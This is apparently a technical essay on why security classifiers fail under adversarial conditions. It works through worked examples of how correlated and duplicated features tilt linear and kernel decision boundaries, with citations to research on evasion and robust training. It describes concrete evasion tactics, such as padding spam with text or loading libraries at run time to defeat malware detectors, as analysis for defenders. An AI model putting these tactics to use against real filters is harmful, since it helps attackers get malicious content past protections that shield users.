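# Why the i.i.d. assumption fails for security classifiers, and how correlated features make their decision boundaries exploitable

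## What the i.i.d. assumption says and how security data break it

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs such as emails, files and network connections into malicious and benign. Engineers fit a mathematical function to labeled examples, then run it on new inputs. Many spam filters, malware detectors and network intrusion detectors work this way. To fit the function and judge how well it works, engineers usually assume that their examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same probability distribution and none depends on another. Attackers have good reasons to break both parts of that assumption. What they gain often depends on a separate property, how the measurements within each example vary together.

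### A classifier with two features

Take a spam filter that looks at only two things in an email: the number of links, x₁, and the number of times the word "meeting" appears, x₂. These measurements are the features, and together they form the feature vector x. The right answer, spam or legitimate, is the label y. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b, the intercept:

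score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Suppose training gave w₁ = 1.5, w₂ = −1 and b = −2, and the filter marks any email with a positive score as spam. An email with three links and one "meeting" scores 4.5 − 1 − 2 = 1.5 and goes to the junk folder. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero, here the line 1.5x₁ − x₂ = 2. If the spammer adds the word "meeting" twice more, the score falls to −0.5, and the same advertisement reaches the inbox with all three links.

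This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes a malicious input at test time so that the classifier labels it benign. Tampering with the training data is a different attack, called poisoning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on evasion back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words got spam past linear filters while keeping the message readable.

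Many security classifiers are support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM has the same score as above, but it picks its weights in a particular way. With labels coded as +1 for malicious and −1 for benign, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

The first term favours a wide empty margin on either side of the boundary. The second adds a penalty for each training example inside the margin or on the wrong side, and the constant C scales that penalty. The score also equals a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples, Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(xᵢ, x) + b, where the similarity function k is the kernel. With k(xᵢ, x) = xᵢ·x, the boundary is flat. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²), similarity decreases with distance and the boundary can curve around clusters of examples.

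### Three assumptions that people run together

"Independence" has different meanings in this field, and picturing the data as a table with one row per email and one column per feature helps distinguish them.

- **Identically distributed examples.** Every row comes from the same distribution p(x, y), including the rows that will arrive after the filter goes into service.
- **Independent examples.** Knowing one row gives no information about any other row. Together with the previous assumption, this makes the probability of the whole table a product over its rows, ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ, yᵢ).
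- **Conditional independence of features.** This one concerns columns. Within one class, knowing one feature says nothing about the others, so that p(x | y) = ∏ⱼ p(xⱼ | y).

The i.i.d. assumption says that rows are independent of each other and come from the same distribution. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on attacks against machine learning, defines it over the examples in the training and test sets and puts no condition on how the features within an example relate to each other. So correlated features do not violate i.i.d. Suppose 40% of the messages in a fixed spam archive contain both "wire" and "transfer" and the other 60% contain neither. Drawing messages at random with replacement gives an i.i.d. sample, even though the two words are perfectly correlated. If the words were conditionally independent given that a message is spam, only 16% of spam would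 contain both.

Rows can also depend on each other whether or not the columns do, as when a spammer sends one message ten thousand times. Naive Bayes filters assume that columns are independent, since they multiply the evidence from each word as if the words were unrelated. An SVM doesn't need that assumption and can use any correlation that helps it separate the training examples.

### What the assumption buys

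Under i.i.d., a test score is a forecast. Engineers set aside some labelled examples, train on the rest, and count the errors on the part they set aside. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the standard guarantee for this procedure, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) deriving it from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far the average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value. With probability at least 1 − δ,

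true error ≤ test error + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of test examples. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the extra term is about 0.014. A filter that errs on 2% of ten thousand test emails therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below 3.4%.

The guarantee holds however strongly the features correlate, because the formula doesn't refer to them. But the rows must be independent. If the ten thousand emails were a hundred different messages with a hundred copies of each, the test would contain only a hundred independent observations, and the extra term would grow to about 0.14. The classifier must also be chosen without looking at the test set. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that when researchers try many models and keep the one with the lowest test error, that error understates the true one, sometimes substantially.

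"True error" here means error on the distribution that supplied the test examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make the same point about test error in general in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they describe it as the best unbiased estimate of error on that distribution. The person who writes the next malicious email decides whether it comes from that distribution.

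### Unusual inputs, sent on purpose

Goodfellow describes two ways attackers violate the i.i.d. assumption. One is to send inputs unlike those in the training data, so that the training and test data are no longer identically distributed.

Most research assumes that the attacker receives an ordinary example and may alter it only slightly, within a permitted set of changes, to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible. Real attackers have more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious file and make only small edits, when they can write any program that still does its job. Similarly, a spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement. Attack data can therefore differ from training data by far more than the small perturbations studied in much of the literature.

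The distribution also changes when no one is targeting a particular classifier. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detectors that update themselves, distinguishes changes in the features, p(x), in the share of each class, p(y), and in the concept, meaning the relation between features and class. Security researchers usually call all three concept drift, and both benign software and malware contribute to it. Research on drift has stayed separate from research on attacks. According to *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), researchers have tested drift-adaptation methods only for accuracy on unattacked data, while existing defences against attack assume that the distribution does not change.

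*EMBER2024* (2025) describes a malware benchmark of 3,238,315 files collected between September 2023 and December 2024, along with a separate "challenge set" of malicious files that no antivirus product detected at first. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detector released with the benchmark catches 94.48% of malicious files in the ordinary test set, at a false positive rate of 1%, but does substantially worse on the 6,315 files in the challenge set. The challenge files differ from the test set because they had already evaded other products. That difference made the test-set detection rate a poor predictor of performance on them, even though nobody built them to fool this detector.

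### One mistake, sent many times

The other departure breaks independence, and it needs no skill at crafting inputs. The attacker sends ordinary examples until the classifier gets one wrong, then sends that one again and again. Gilmer and colleagues call the basic version, in which the attacker simply hopes that an unmodified example will slip through, the test set attack. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what repetition adds. If the classifier's ordinary error rate is r, the attacker needs 1/r attempts on average to find a mistake. Over m attempts in total, the error rate under attack is roughly

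(m − 1/r) / m

With an ordinary error rate of r = 0.02 and m = 10,000 attempts, the attacker searches for about 50 attempts and then succeeds on the remaining 9,950, which raises the error rate from 2% to about 99.5%. To keep the error rate under attack to 5% over the same number of attempts, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in ten thousand.

The relevant error rate for a malware detector is the share of malicious files it misses. At the setting above, the EMBER2024 detector misses 5.52% of those in its test set. By Goodfellow's reasoning, an attacker who draws files like these would need about 18 tries, on average, to find one that the detector misses.

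Most defences do nothing about this. Adversarial training, in which engineers train on inputs altered to raise the classifier's loss, is meant to help with unusual inputs, but it generally leaves r unchanged or makes it slightly worse. Randomising the verdict helps a little, but an attacker can still repeat an input that the classifier gets wrong more than half the time. Goodfellow concludes that any fixed classifier is an easy target and that a defence must change while in use. His toy example is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to judge one it has seen before. He acknowledges its faults: two people may legitimately receive the same email, an attacker can add a little noise to each copy, and an attacker with a private copy of the model can collect many different misclassified inputs in advance.

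A similar contest had already taken place. Biggio and Roli recount that around 2006 spammers moved their text into attached images, and defenders responded by storing signatures of known spam images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, so the signatures made reuse harder but did not stop it.

How much the attack matters in practice depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Goodfellow compares a guarded door that uses face recognition, where a failed attempt may end in arrest, to a detector of fake images that anyone can probe from anonymous accounts. It also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular input to get through. Someone who has to deliver one specific program has a harder search than a propagandist, who may be content with any damaging image.

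Gilmer and colleagues hold that a defence which raises ordinary test error should count as making the system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, recorded a different view in the same paper, arguing that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat. His later calculations support this view when attackers can probe without penalty and the classifier stays in service for a long time. When each attempt carries a risk, a lower error rate still helps because it lengthens the attacker's search.

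### What the attacker knows, and what a change costs

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls attackers with full knowledge white-box, those with little or none black-box, and those in between gray-box. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit inputs and read the verdicts. White-box tests show the worst case, but attackers can often succeed with less knowledge by training a substitute classifier on similar data, finding inputs that fool it, and trying them on the real one. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker needs some idea of what the system measures. For example, inserting code that never runs won't fool a detector that analyzes how a program behaves.

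An attacker who knows which feature to change may still be unable to change it. The spammer in the example cannot set x₂ to 3 directly; he has to write an email that produces that value. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this distinction. The problem space consists of real objects such as emails, programs and network packets. A feature mapping φ turns each object z into a vector φ(z) = x in the feature space. The best change to x is quite easy to calculate, but for software there is usually no way to invert φ, so the attacker must search among real modifications for one whose features are close to the desired point.

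Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions on that search. The attacker must be able to make the modification, and adding code is often easier than removing it. The modified object must keep its function, and it should look plausible to a human inspector. The modification must also survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs. These conditions largely determine how much effort, lost function or risk of discovery the attacker must accept to change a feature.

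Features in security data are also correlated, so changing one often changes others. Adding a sentence with the word "meeting" lengthens the email and brings in other words. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) traces them to the correlations and constraints that real traffic must respect, and criticizes existing attacks on real traffic for not checking that the altered traffic still does harm. That is a fair objection to attacks that exist only as feature vectors, but it does not rule out attacks on real objects. Pierazzi and colleagues produced thousands of evasive Android apps, each in a few minutes.

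### Where correlation comes in

Correlation between features can hurt a classifier in two quite different ways.

A model may wrongly ignore correlation between features. If "wire" and "transfer" always appear together, a filter that assumes conditional independence counts the same evidence twice and produces overconfident scores. This error comes from the model's assumption and occurs even on i.i.d. data with no attacker. An attacker can exploit it by adding a group of related harmless words, because the filter counts each one as separate evidence that the message is legitimate.

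A model may also rightly learn a correlation and rely on it. Suppose the malware in a training set came from a toolkit that always imports a certain library and stamps the file with a certain date. A detector that uses both features may be the best possible one for those data, and an i.i.d. test will show this. The next malware author can easily change the date and keep the library, breaking the correlation. The two features occurred together because of how one toolkit built its files. If the file format required the combination, or the program needed it to run, the attacker could not have separated the features so easily.

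We call the weakness in this last case boundary bias, meaning a tilt of the decision boundary toward directions that fit the correlations in the training data but that an attacker can easily change. The term does not refer to the intercept b, which engineers also call a bias, or to unfair treatment of social groups. The nearest idea in the literature comes from *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which measures the angle between a linear classifier and one that assigns each input to the class with the nearer average. The paper's main result is that a boundary can tilt until tiny changes cross it while classification performance stays the same. The analysis covers only geometry, but in security it also matters how easily an attacker can change each feature. A modest tilt toward an easily changed feature may be enough for an attack, while even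 a steep tilt is useless to the attacker if nobody can alter the feature.

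## How correlated features tilt a linear or kernel boundary: a worked example

Take a spam filter with two features, the number of links in an email, x₁, and the length of its text, x₂. Longer emails tend to contain more links, so the two features are correlated within each class. Suppose spam has more links on average than legitimate email but the same average length, so that length alone carries no information about the class. The most accurate filter for such data still gives length almost as much weight as links, and a spammer can exploit that weight by padding the message with harmless text.

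### The most accurate boundary

To put numbers on this, let each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Spam has mean +μ, legitimate mail has mean −μ, and the two classes are equally common. They share a covariance matrix Σ, the table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. With both features shifted and rescaled, let

μ = (1, 0) and Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

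where the semicolon separates the rows. Each feature has variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9.

Within a class that has mean m, the probability density of an email x depends only on

δ²(x, m) = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

and falls as δ grows. The quantity δ is the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for the scale and correlation of the features. A long email with many links is close to the mean by this measure, because length and links usually go together. An equally long email with few links is far from it.

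The filter makes the fewest errors if it picks the class whose mean is nearer in Mahalanobis distance. Expanding the two squares and subtracting removes every term that is quadratic in x:

δ²(x, −μ) − δ²(x, μ) = 4 μᵀ Σ⁻¹ x

So the best rule is to flag an email when μᵀΣ⁻¹x is positive, which is a linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ and intercept zero. Here Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.19) × [1, −0.9; −0.9, 1], so w ≈ (5.26, −4.74).

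Dividing by 5.26 leaves x₁ − 0.9x₂, which is the link count minus the number predicted from the length. The subtraction cuts the variance of the noise in the link count from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the class means at +1 and −1. Each mean is now 2.29 standard deviations from the boundary, so only 1.1% of each class falls on the wrong side.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor: it has no class information of its own and gets weight because it cancels noise in a correlated feature. The simplest case, in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d a disturbance. The weights (1, −1) then recover s exactly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the Gaussian case for any standard deviations s₁ and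 s₂ and any correlation c, and find

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

The ratio has no upper limit. If x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, its weight is nine times that of x₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) states more generally that linear models can give arbitrarily high weights to features with no statistical association with the label.

This matters to anyone who inspects a filter by reading its weights. Wilming and colleagues show that several popular explanation methods, including shuffling a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy, also mark the suppressor as important. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix avoids this, because Σw = μ = (1, 0), so the entry for length is zero. An engineer can use Σw to see which features carry class information, but w is more useful to an attacker because it gives the change in score per unit change in each feature.

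### What padding gains the spammer

The average spam email is at (1, 0) and scores 5.26. Each standard deviation of extra length lowers the score by 4.74, so padding the email by 1.11 standard deviations brings the score to zero, and any more gets it past the filter with all its links. This is a simple form of boundary bias, since padding takes the spammer almost no effort.

A defender could tilt the boundary less. The table compares the most accurate boundary with one that uses the weights (Σ + I)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix, and with one that ignores length. For any weights w, the error rate without an attack is Q(w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)), where Q(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution above t. The straight-line distance from the malicious mean to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖, and the distance when only x₂ changes is w·μ/|w₂|.

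| Boundary | Weights, scaled so that w₁ = 1 | Error without attack | Distance from malicious mean | Change in x₂ alone that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full covariance, Σ⁻¹μ | (1, −0.90) | 1.1% | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| (Σ + I)⁻¹μ | (1, −0.45) | 5.5% | 0.91 | 2.22 |
| x₁ only | (1, 0) | 15.9% | 1.00 | No change suffices |

The best boundary depends on what spammers do. On unaltered mail, the full-covariance filter is by far the best of the three. If every spammer pads by 1.11, the full-covariance filter misses 50% of spam, the middle filter misses 21%, and the filter that ignores length still misses 15.9%.

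*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* measures tilt relative to the boundary that assigns each point to the class with the nearer average in Euclidean distance. In this example, that is the x₁-only boundary. The full-covariance boundary tilts 42 degrees from it, and the middle boundary tilts 24 degrees.

With one suppressor and two features of equal variance, the straight-line distance falls only to 0.71 as the correlation approaches 1. Additional suppressors reduce it further. Suppose x₁ contains the signal plus k separate disturbances, and k other features each measure one of them. The weights (1, −1, ..., −1) then classify perfectly, but the distance from either mean to the boundary is 1/√(k + 1). With 24 disturbances the distance is 0.2, and a test on unaltered mail would still show no errors.

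Mahalanobis distance is a misleading measure of what this attack costs the spammer. Padding the average spam email by 1.11 moves it 2.55 units, because long emails with so few extra links are rare in the training data. Removing links until x₁ falls to zero moves it only 2.29 units. For the spammer, though, padding is the smaller change, because links bring in money and padding costs almost nothing.

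### The best boundary against a Euclidean budget

The middle row of the table comes from a standard model of the attacker. Suppose the attacker can move an input by any vector of length at most ε. The most damaging move against a linear classifier points straight at the boundary and changes the score by ε‖w‖. The error under attack is therefore

Q((w·μ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw))

The defender wants the fraction inside Q to be as large as possible. Multiplying w by a constant doesn't change it, so the defender can hold wᵀΣw fixed and maximise the numerator. Using a Lagrange multiplier for the fixed quantity, and then rescaling w to absorb the multiplier, gives

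μ − ε w/‖w‖ = Σw

Moving the second term to the right and writing λ for ε/‖w‖ turns this into

(Σ + λI) w = μ, so that w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

The defender's weights follow the ordinary formula, with λ added to the variance of every feature. In the example, the weight ratio becomes −0.9/(1 + λ), so the boundary tilts less as the budget grows. The middle boundary has λ = 1 and ‖w‖ = 0.69, so it is the best choice against a budget of ε = 0.69. At that budget it misclassifies 35% of inputs, compared with 38% for the x₁-only boundary and 43% for the full-covariance one.

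The best λ depends on the attack budget ε. Against a smaller budget of 0.5, the full-covariance boundary has an error of 23% and the λ = 1 boundary 24%, so a defender who prepared for the stronger attack would do slightly worse than one who hadn't prepared. The best λ for that budget is about 0.23, with an error of 21%. As ε approaches 1, which is half the distance between the class means, the best λ grows without limit and the error approaches 50%.

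Could a curved boundary do better? For these Gaussian classes it could not: *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers, for any convex attack set that is symmetric about zero. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate the result as

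w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

where z is the permitted shift that leaves μ − z with the smallest Mahalanobis length. The attacker pulls the two class means as close together as the budget allows, and the defender then applies the ordinary formula to the shifted classes. For a Euclidean budget z = εw/‖w‖, which gives the form above.

The general version also covers a spammer who can only pad emails. Once x₂ can move by 0.9, the best shift puts the spam mean at (1, 0.9) and the legitimate mean at (−1, −0.9). Among emails with a given number of links, both classes then have the same average length, so length no longer helps separate them. The optimal weights become (1, 0), which means the defender should drop length. A Euclidean budget never produces these weights before classification becomes hopeless, because it treats a unit of padding the same as a unit of links.

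At the other extreme, the set of changes permitted to the attacker might have the same shape as Σ. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* shows that Σ⁻¹μ is then the best choice at every budget, so the tilted boundary is not a weakness and the defender loses no accuracy by making the classifier robust. Whether the tilt is a weakness therefore depends on whether changes that are rare in the data are also hard for the attacker to make.

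All these formulas are for an attacker who can alter both classes, but spammers alter only spam. A budget of ε on malicious inputs alone gives the same weights as a budget of ε/2 on both classes, and shifts the intercept so that the filter flags more mail. The λ = 1 weights therefore suit a one-sided budget of 1.38, and length becomes useless once spammers can pad by 1.8.

### The Gaussian theorem of Ilyas and colleagues

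Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reach a similar formula from a different starting point. They fit a mean and a covariance matrix to two Gaussian classes by maximum likelihood, that is, they choose the values under which the data are most probable. In the robust version an attacker first moves each example, within a Euclidean budget, to make it as improbable as possible. For small budgets the fitted mean is still the true one, but the fitted covariance becomes

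Σᵣ = ½Σ + tI + √(tΣ + ¼Σ²)

where t is a positive constant that shrinks to zero with the budget. (The paper writes it as 1/λ, with a λ that works in the opposite direction to the one above.) Ilyas and colleagues describe the result as a blend of the data's own geometry with the attacker's.

The formula changes the variance in each principal direction of Σ separately. In the spam example, the variance is 1.9 in the direction (1, 1), where links and length rise together, and 0.1 in the direction (1, −1), where they move apart. With t = 0.1, these variances become 2.10 and 0.26, and the weight ratio changes from −0.90 to −0.78. Adding 0.1 to each variance would give 2.0 and 0.2 instead. In general, the theorem adds between t and 2t to every variance, so the result is similar but not identical to Σ + λI.

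The two results concern different problems, though. An attacker who wants to make an email improbable ignores classification error and pushes the email away from the centre of its own class, which may mean away from the boundary. The theorem also applies to a relaxed problem, in which the budget holds only on average over the examples. The relaxed problem matches the original exactly only as the number of features goes to infinity. A defender who wants the lowest error against a given budget should use (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ.

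A companion theorem measures the effect of the mismatch between the two geometries. It assumes a penalty on the attacker that grows with the size of the change, and gives the loss added to the ordinary, non-robust fit. For a fixed total variance, this added loss is smallest when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. With a penalty constant of 20, the added loss is 3.05 for the spam example and 0.22 for two uncorrelated features with the same variances.

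Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label on ordinary data but an attacker can destroy or reverse the connection. Length doesn't fit this definition because it never predicted the label, but the combination x₁ − 0.9x₂ fits once the attacker can add enough padding. They acknowledge that a non-robust feature can arise this way, from a robust useful feature and a useless one, but argue that their experiments rule out that explanation for the images they studied.

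In one of those experiments, they gave each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a random label and then altered the image slightly so that an existing classifier would assign it that label. A new network trained on these seemingly mislabelled images still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. Fragile patterns can therefore be real regularities in the data, like the correlation between links and length.

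*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilt along directions in which the data vary little. In the Gaussian example, preparing the classifier for a Euclidean attacker reduces the tilt, but the tilt disappears only in the limit where no classifier works. Ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights, moves the boundary along the same path. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* finds that a very strong penalty brings the classifier close to the nearest-average rule, while a very weak one lets the boundary tilt until strong adversarial examples appear.

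### One signal copied into nine columns

Correlation can also come from measuring one thing several times. Suppose a malware detector has ten features, each coded +1 or −1. Nine of them each record whether a program's import table lists a different function from the same library, and in the training data these nine always share the same value, a. The tenth feature, b, records something unrelated to the library. The training set has one malicious example with +1 in every column and one benign example with −1 in every column.

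A hard-margin SVM, which allows no training errors, finds the boundary farthest from the nearest training point. As Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, explain, its weight vector is always a combination of training examples, w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Both examples here push w in the direction (1, ..., 1), so all ten columns get the same weight. The malicious example must score 1, which makes each weight 0.1. Combining the copies gives

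score = 0.9a + 0.1b

With only one column for a, the score would be 0.5a + 0.5b. The nine copies add no new information, but they raise the weight on a from 0.5 to 0.9.

The L2 penalty, ‖w‖², causes the tilt. Placing a total weight W on one column adds W² to the penalty. Spreading it evenly over k copies adds k(W/k)² = W²/k, which is smaller by a factor of k. Minimising W²/k + (1 − W)² gives W = k/(k + 1), or 0.9 for nine copies. A naive Bayes filter also counts copies repeatedly, but it does so because it treats them as independent evidence.

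The copies make the detector harder to evade by editing columns one at a time, but easier to evade with an action that changes all the copies at once. Changing one column from +1 to −1 lowers the malicious program's score by 0.2, so an attacker who edits columns individually must change six of them to get a benign verdict. Without copies, a single change brings the program to the boundary. But if the attacker rewrites the program to load the library only at run time, that one action removes all nine names from the import table. The score drops to −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, and the detector labels the program benign.

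The copies increase the malicious example's distance to the boundary in feature space from 1.41 to 3.16, but this does not make the detector safer. If a could take intermediate values, the change in a needed to reach the boundary would fall from 2 to 1.11. The Euclidean distance grows because it includes all nine coordinated changes, even when the attacker makes them in one step.

With an L1 penalty, by contrast, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, any non-negative weights that add up to 1 are optimal. The solver may spread the weight evenly, put it all on b, or put it all on one copy. In the last case, changing that single column takes the malicious program's score from 1 to −1. In real data the copies differ slightly, and chance variation in the sample can decide which one gets the weight.

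Another kind of attacker can move every feature by up to ε at the same time. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives the error of a linear classifier under this attack, which can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The optimal classifier against this attacker can give a suppressor zero weight. In the spam example, this happens to length once both features can move by 0.47.

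Dan and colleagues use an example to show how much the type of attack budget matters. Take 100 uncorrelated features with variance 1. In one problem every feature has a mean of ±0.6, and in the other a single feature has a mean of ±6 and the rest carry no information. Without an attack, the two problems are equally easy, with error rates far below one in a million. If the attacker can move every feature by 0.6, no classifier for the first problem does better than chance, while the second can still be solved almost perfectly. Spreading evidence across many features protects against an attacker who can change only a few of them, but not against one who can change them all a little with a single action. Defences that cap individual weights, as some Android malware detectors do, also face this risk.

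### Copies inside an RBF kernel

Moving to a curved boundary doesn't remove the problem. An RBF kernel computes similarity from squared distance, and with nine copies the squared distance between two programs is

9(a − a′)² + (b − b′)²

The copied signal, a, counts nine times in the squared distance. If γ = 0.1, two programs that differ by 1 in a alone have a similarity of exp(−0.9) = 0.41, while two that differ by 1 in b alone have a similarity of exp(−0.1) = 0.90.

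With the same two training examples, the RBF classifier gives both the same coefficient and therefore chooses whichever example is nearer. A program is nearer to the malicious one when

9(a − 1)² + (b − 1)² < 9(a + 1)² + (b + 1)²

which simplifies to 9a + b > 0. This is exactly the boundary of the linear SVM. After the attacker removes all nine names, the program's squared distance is 36 from the malicious example and 4 from the benign one. The similarities are 0.03 and 0.67. Without copies both distances would be 4, leaving the program on the boundary.

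A larger training set would let the boundary curve, but the kernel would still count signal a nine times in every distance. Changing γ doesn't help either, because it multiplies the whole squared distance. An engineer who knows that the nine columns belong together can divide each by 3. Their combined contribution to the squared distance is then (a − a′)², and in the linear SVM each signal's total weight returns to 0.5.

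### What standardising and whitening change

Standardising subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This prevents a feature from dominating an SVM merely because its units produce large numbers, but it does not change the correlations between features. The features in the spam example were already standardised, and the nine copies still carried the same information.

Standardising also doesn't change the filter Σ⁻¹μ in any way that matters to the attacker. If length had a standard deviation of 0.1 in its original units, the weight ratio would be −9 and the attacker could reach the boundary by changing length by 0.111. After standardising, the ratio is −0.9 and the required change is 1.11 standard deviations, which is the same amount of padding.

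Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, observed a related weakness in standardised image data. They trained a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and a neural network to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, then attacked each with limited changes to the pixels. The attacks changed many pixels near the image edge that carry very little information. These pixels hardly vary in the training data, so a weight on them does no harm until an attacker changes them.

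Removing the pixels with low variability cut the number of features from 784 to 298 but barely reduced the error under attack. Izmailov and colleagues then scored each remaining pixel by how much information it gave about the digit on its own and kept only 17. This substantially reduced the error under attack but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The same test would discard length from the spam filter, because length on its own gives no information about the class. Removing it would raise the filter's ordinary error from 1.1% to 15.9%.

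Standardising gives every feature variance 1, and whitening also removes the correlations between features. It applies a linear transformation such as x′ = Σ^(−1/2)x. If Σ is the covariance within each class, ordinary distance between whitened points equals Mahalanobis distance between the original ones. This fixes the duplicate problem for classifiers that depend on distance or penalise weights. If a and b vary separately within each class, the nine copies become a single direction with variance 1, so each signal counts once.

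Exact copies make Σ impossible to invert, however, because the data don't vary in the directions where copies disagree. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) handles nearly singular covariance matrices by adding a small number to each diagonal entry, which is the same as adding λI.

Whitening magnifies the directions in which the data vary least. In the spam example, it multiplies differences along (1, −1) by 3.2 and shrinks differences along (1, 1) to 0.73 of their size. For two nearly identical features with a correlation of 0.99, it multiplies the difference between them by 10. This can help an anomaly detector, because an attacker who edits only one of the features creates a conspicuous mismatch. In a classifier, though, a small error in estimating the low-variance directions can become a large weight that the attacker can exploit.

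Whitening also can't remove a suppressor from the best linear boundary. The transformation is reversible, and a linear score on whitened features is still a linear score on the original ones, so the most accurate linear boundary flags the same emails as before. Clark and colleagues tried five transformations on a two-feature suppressor problem like this one. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with what remains after predicting it from the others, gave the second transformed feature a weight of zero.

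In the spam example, partial regression does not stop the padding attack. It replaces the link count with x₁ − 0.9x₂, which still depends on length, so padding by 1.11 still brings the average spam email to the boundary. Clark and colleagues studied whether explanations identify the right features, not resistance to attack, and they note that even the zero weight generally won't hold with more than two features.

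### Which results need the Gaussian model

The error rates in the table depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption. Without it, Cantelli's inequality still guarantees that if a class mean lies r standard deviations from the boundary, at most 1/(1 + r²) of the class falls on the wrong side. For the full-covariance filter, this bound is 16%, compared with an error of 1.1% under the Gaussian model. For the other two boundaries, the bounds are 28% and 50%. The weights Σ⁻¹μ make r as large as possible for any distribution, and (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ does the same under a Euclidean attack. The evasion distances depend only on the weights, and the copied-column arithmetic does not depend on the distribution.

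The claim that no other classifier does better depends on the model, including the assumption that both classes share one covariance matrix. If links and length were closely correlated in legitimate mail but not in spam, the quadratic terms would no longer cancel and the most accurate boundary would be curved. A feature can also be informative even if its average is the same in both classes. For example, if spam consisted of very short and very long messages, length would help identify it even though the average length didn't differ.

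Many security features are also counts or yes/no values, so an attacker may have no way to change one by exactly 1.11.

The example supplies μ and Σ, but a real defender has to estimate them. Dan and colleagues show that plugging estimates into the robust formula works well for Gaussian data. At a fixed level of difficulty, the extra error is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training examples. Their result assumes that the training examples are i.i.d., so repeated copies of a message in a spam archive don't count as additional examples.

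## Spam filters: words counted as independent, and words that replace one another

A spam filter that tracks every word in its users' mail has too many features for a full covariance matrix. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained filters on almost 290,000 features, for which Σ would have about 42 billion distinct entries. Naive Bayes, which they call the most popular spam filter of the time, avoids this problem by assuming conditional independence, so an engineer only has to estimate how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

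### One clue counted twice

Naive Bayes starts with the odds that any email is spam and multiplies them by one factor per feature:

P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x) = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × ∏ⱼ P(xⱼ | spam) / P(xⱼ | legitimate)

Suppose "wire" and "transfer" always occur together, in 30% of spam and 10% of legitimate email. Finding both should multiply the odds of spam by three, because the second word adds no information to the first. Naive Bayes multiplies by three for each word and gets nine. If the two classes are equally common, the correct probability of spam is 75%, but the filter calculates 90%. For ten words that always occur together, the factor would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, when it should still be three. (These figures leave out the weaker evidence from words that are absent.)

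Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which each of the two words has a weight of ln 3, about 1.10. Naive Bayes is therefore a linear classifier whose weights are set without using Σ.

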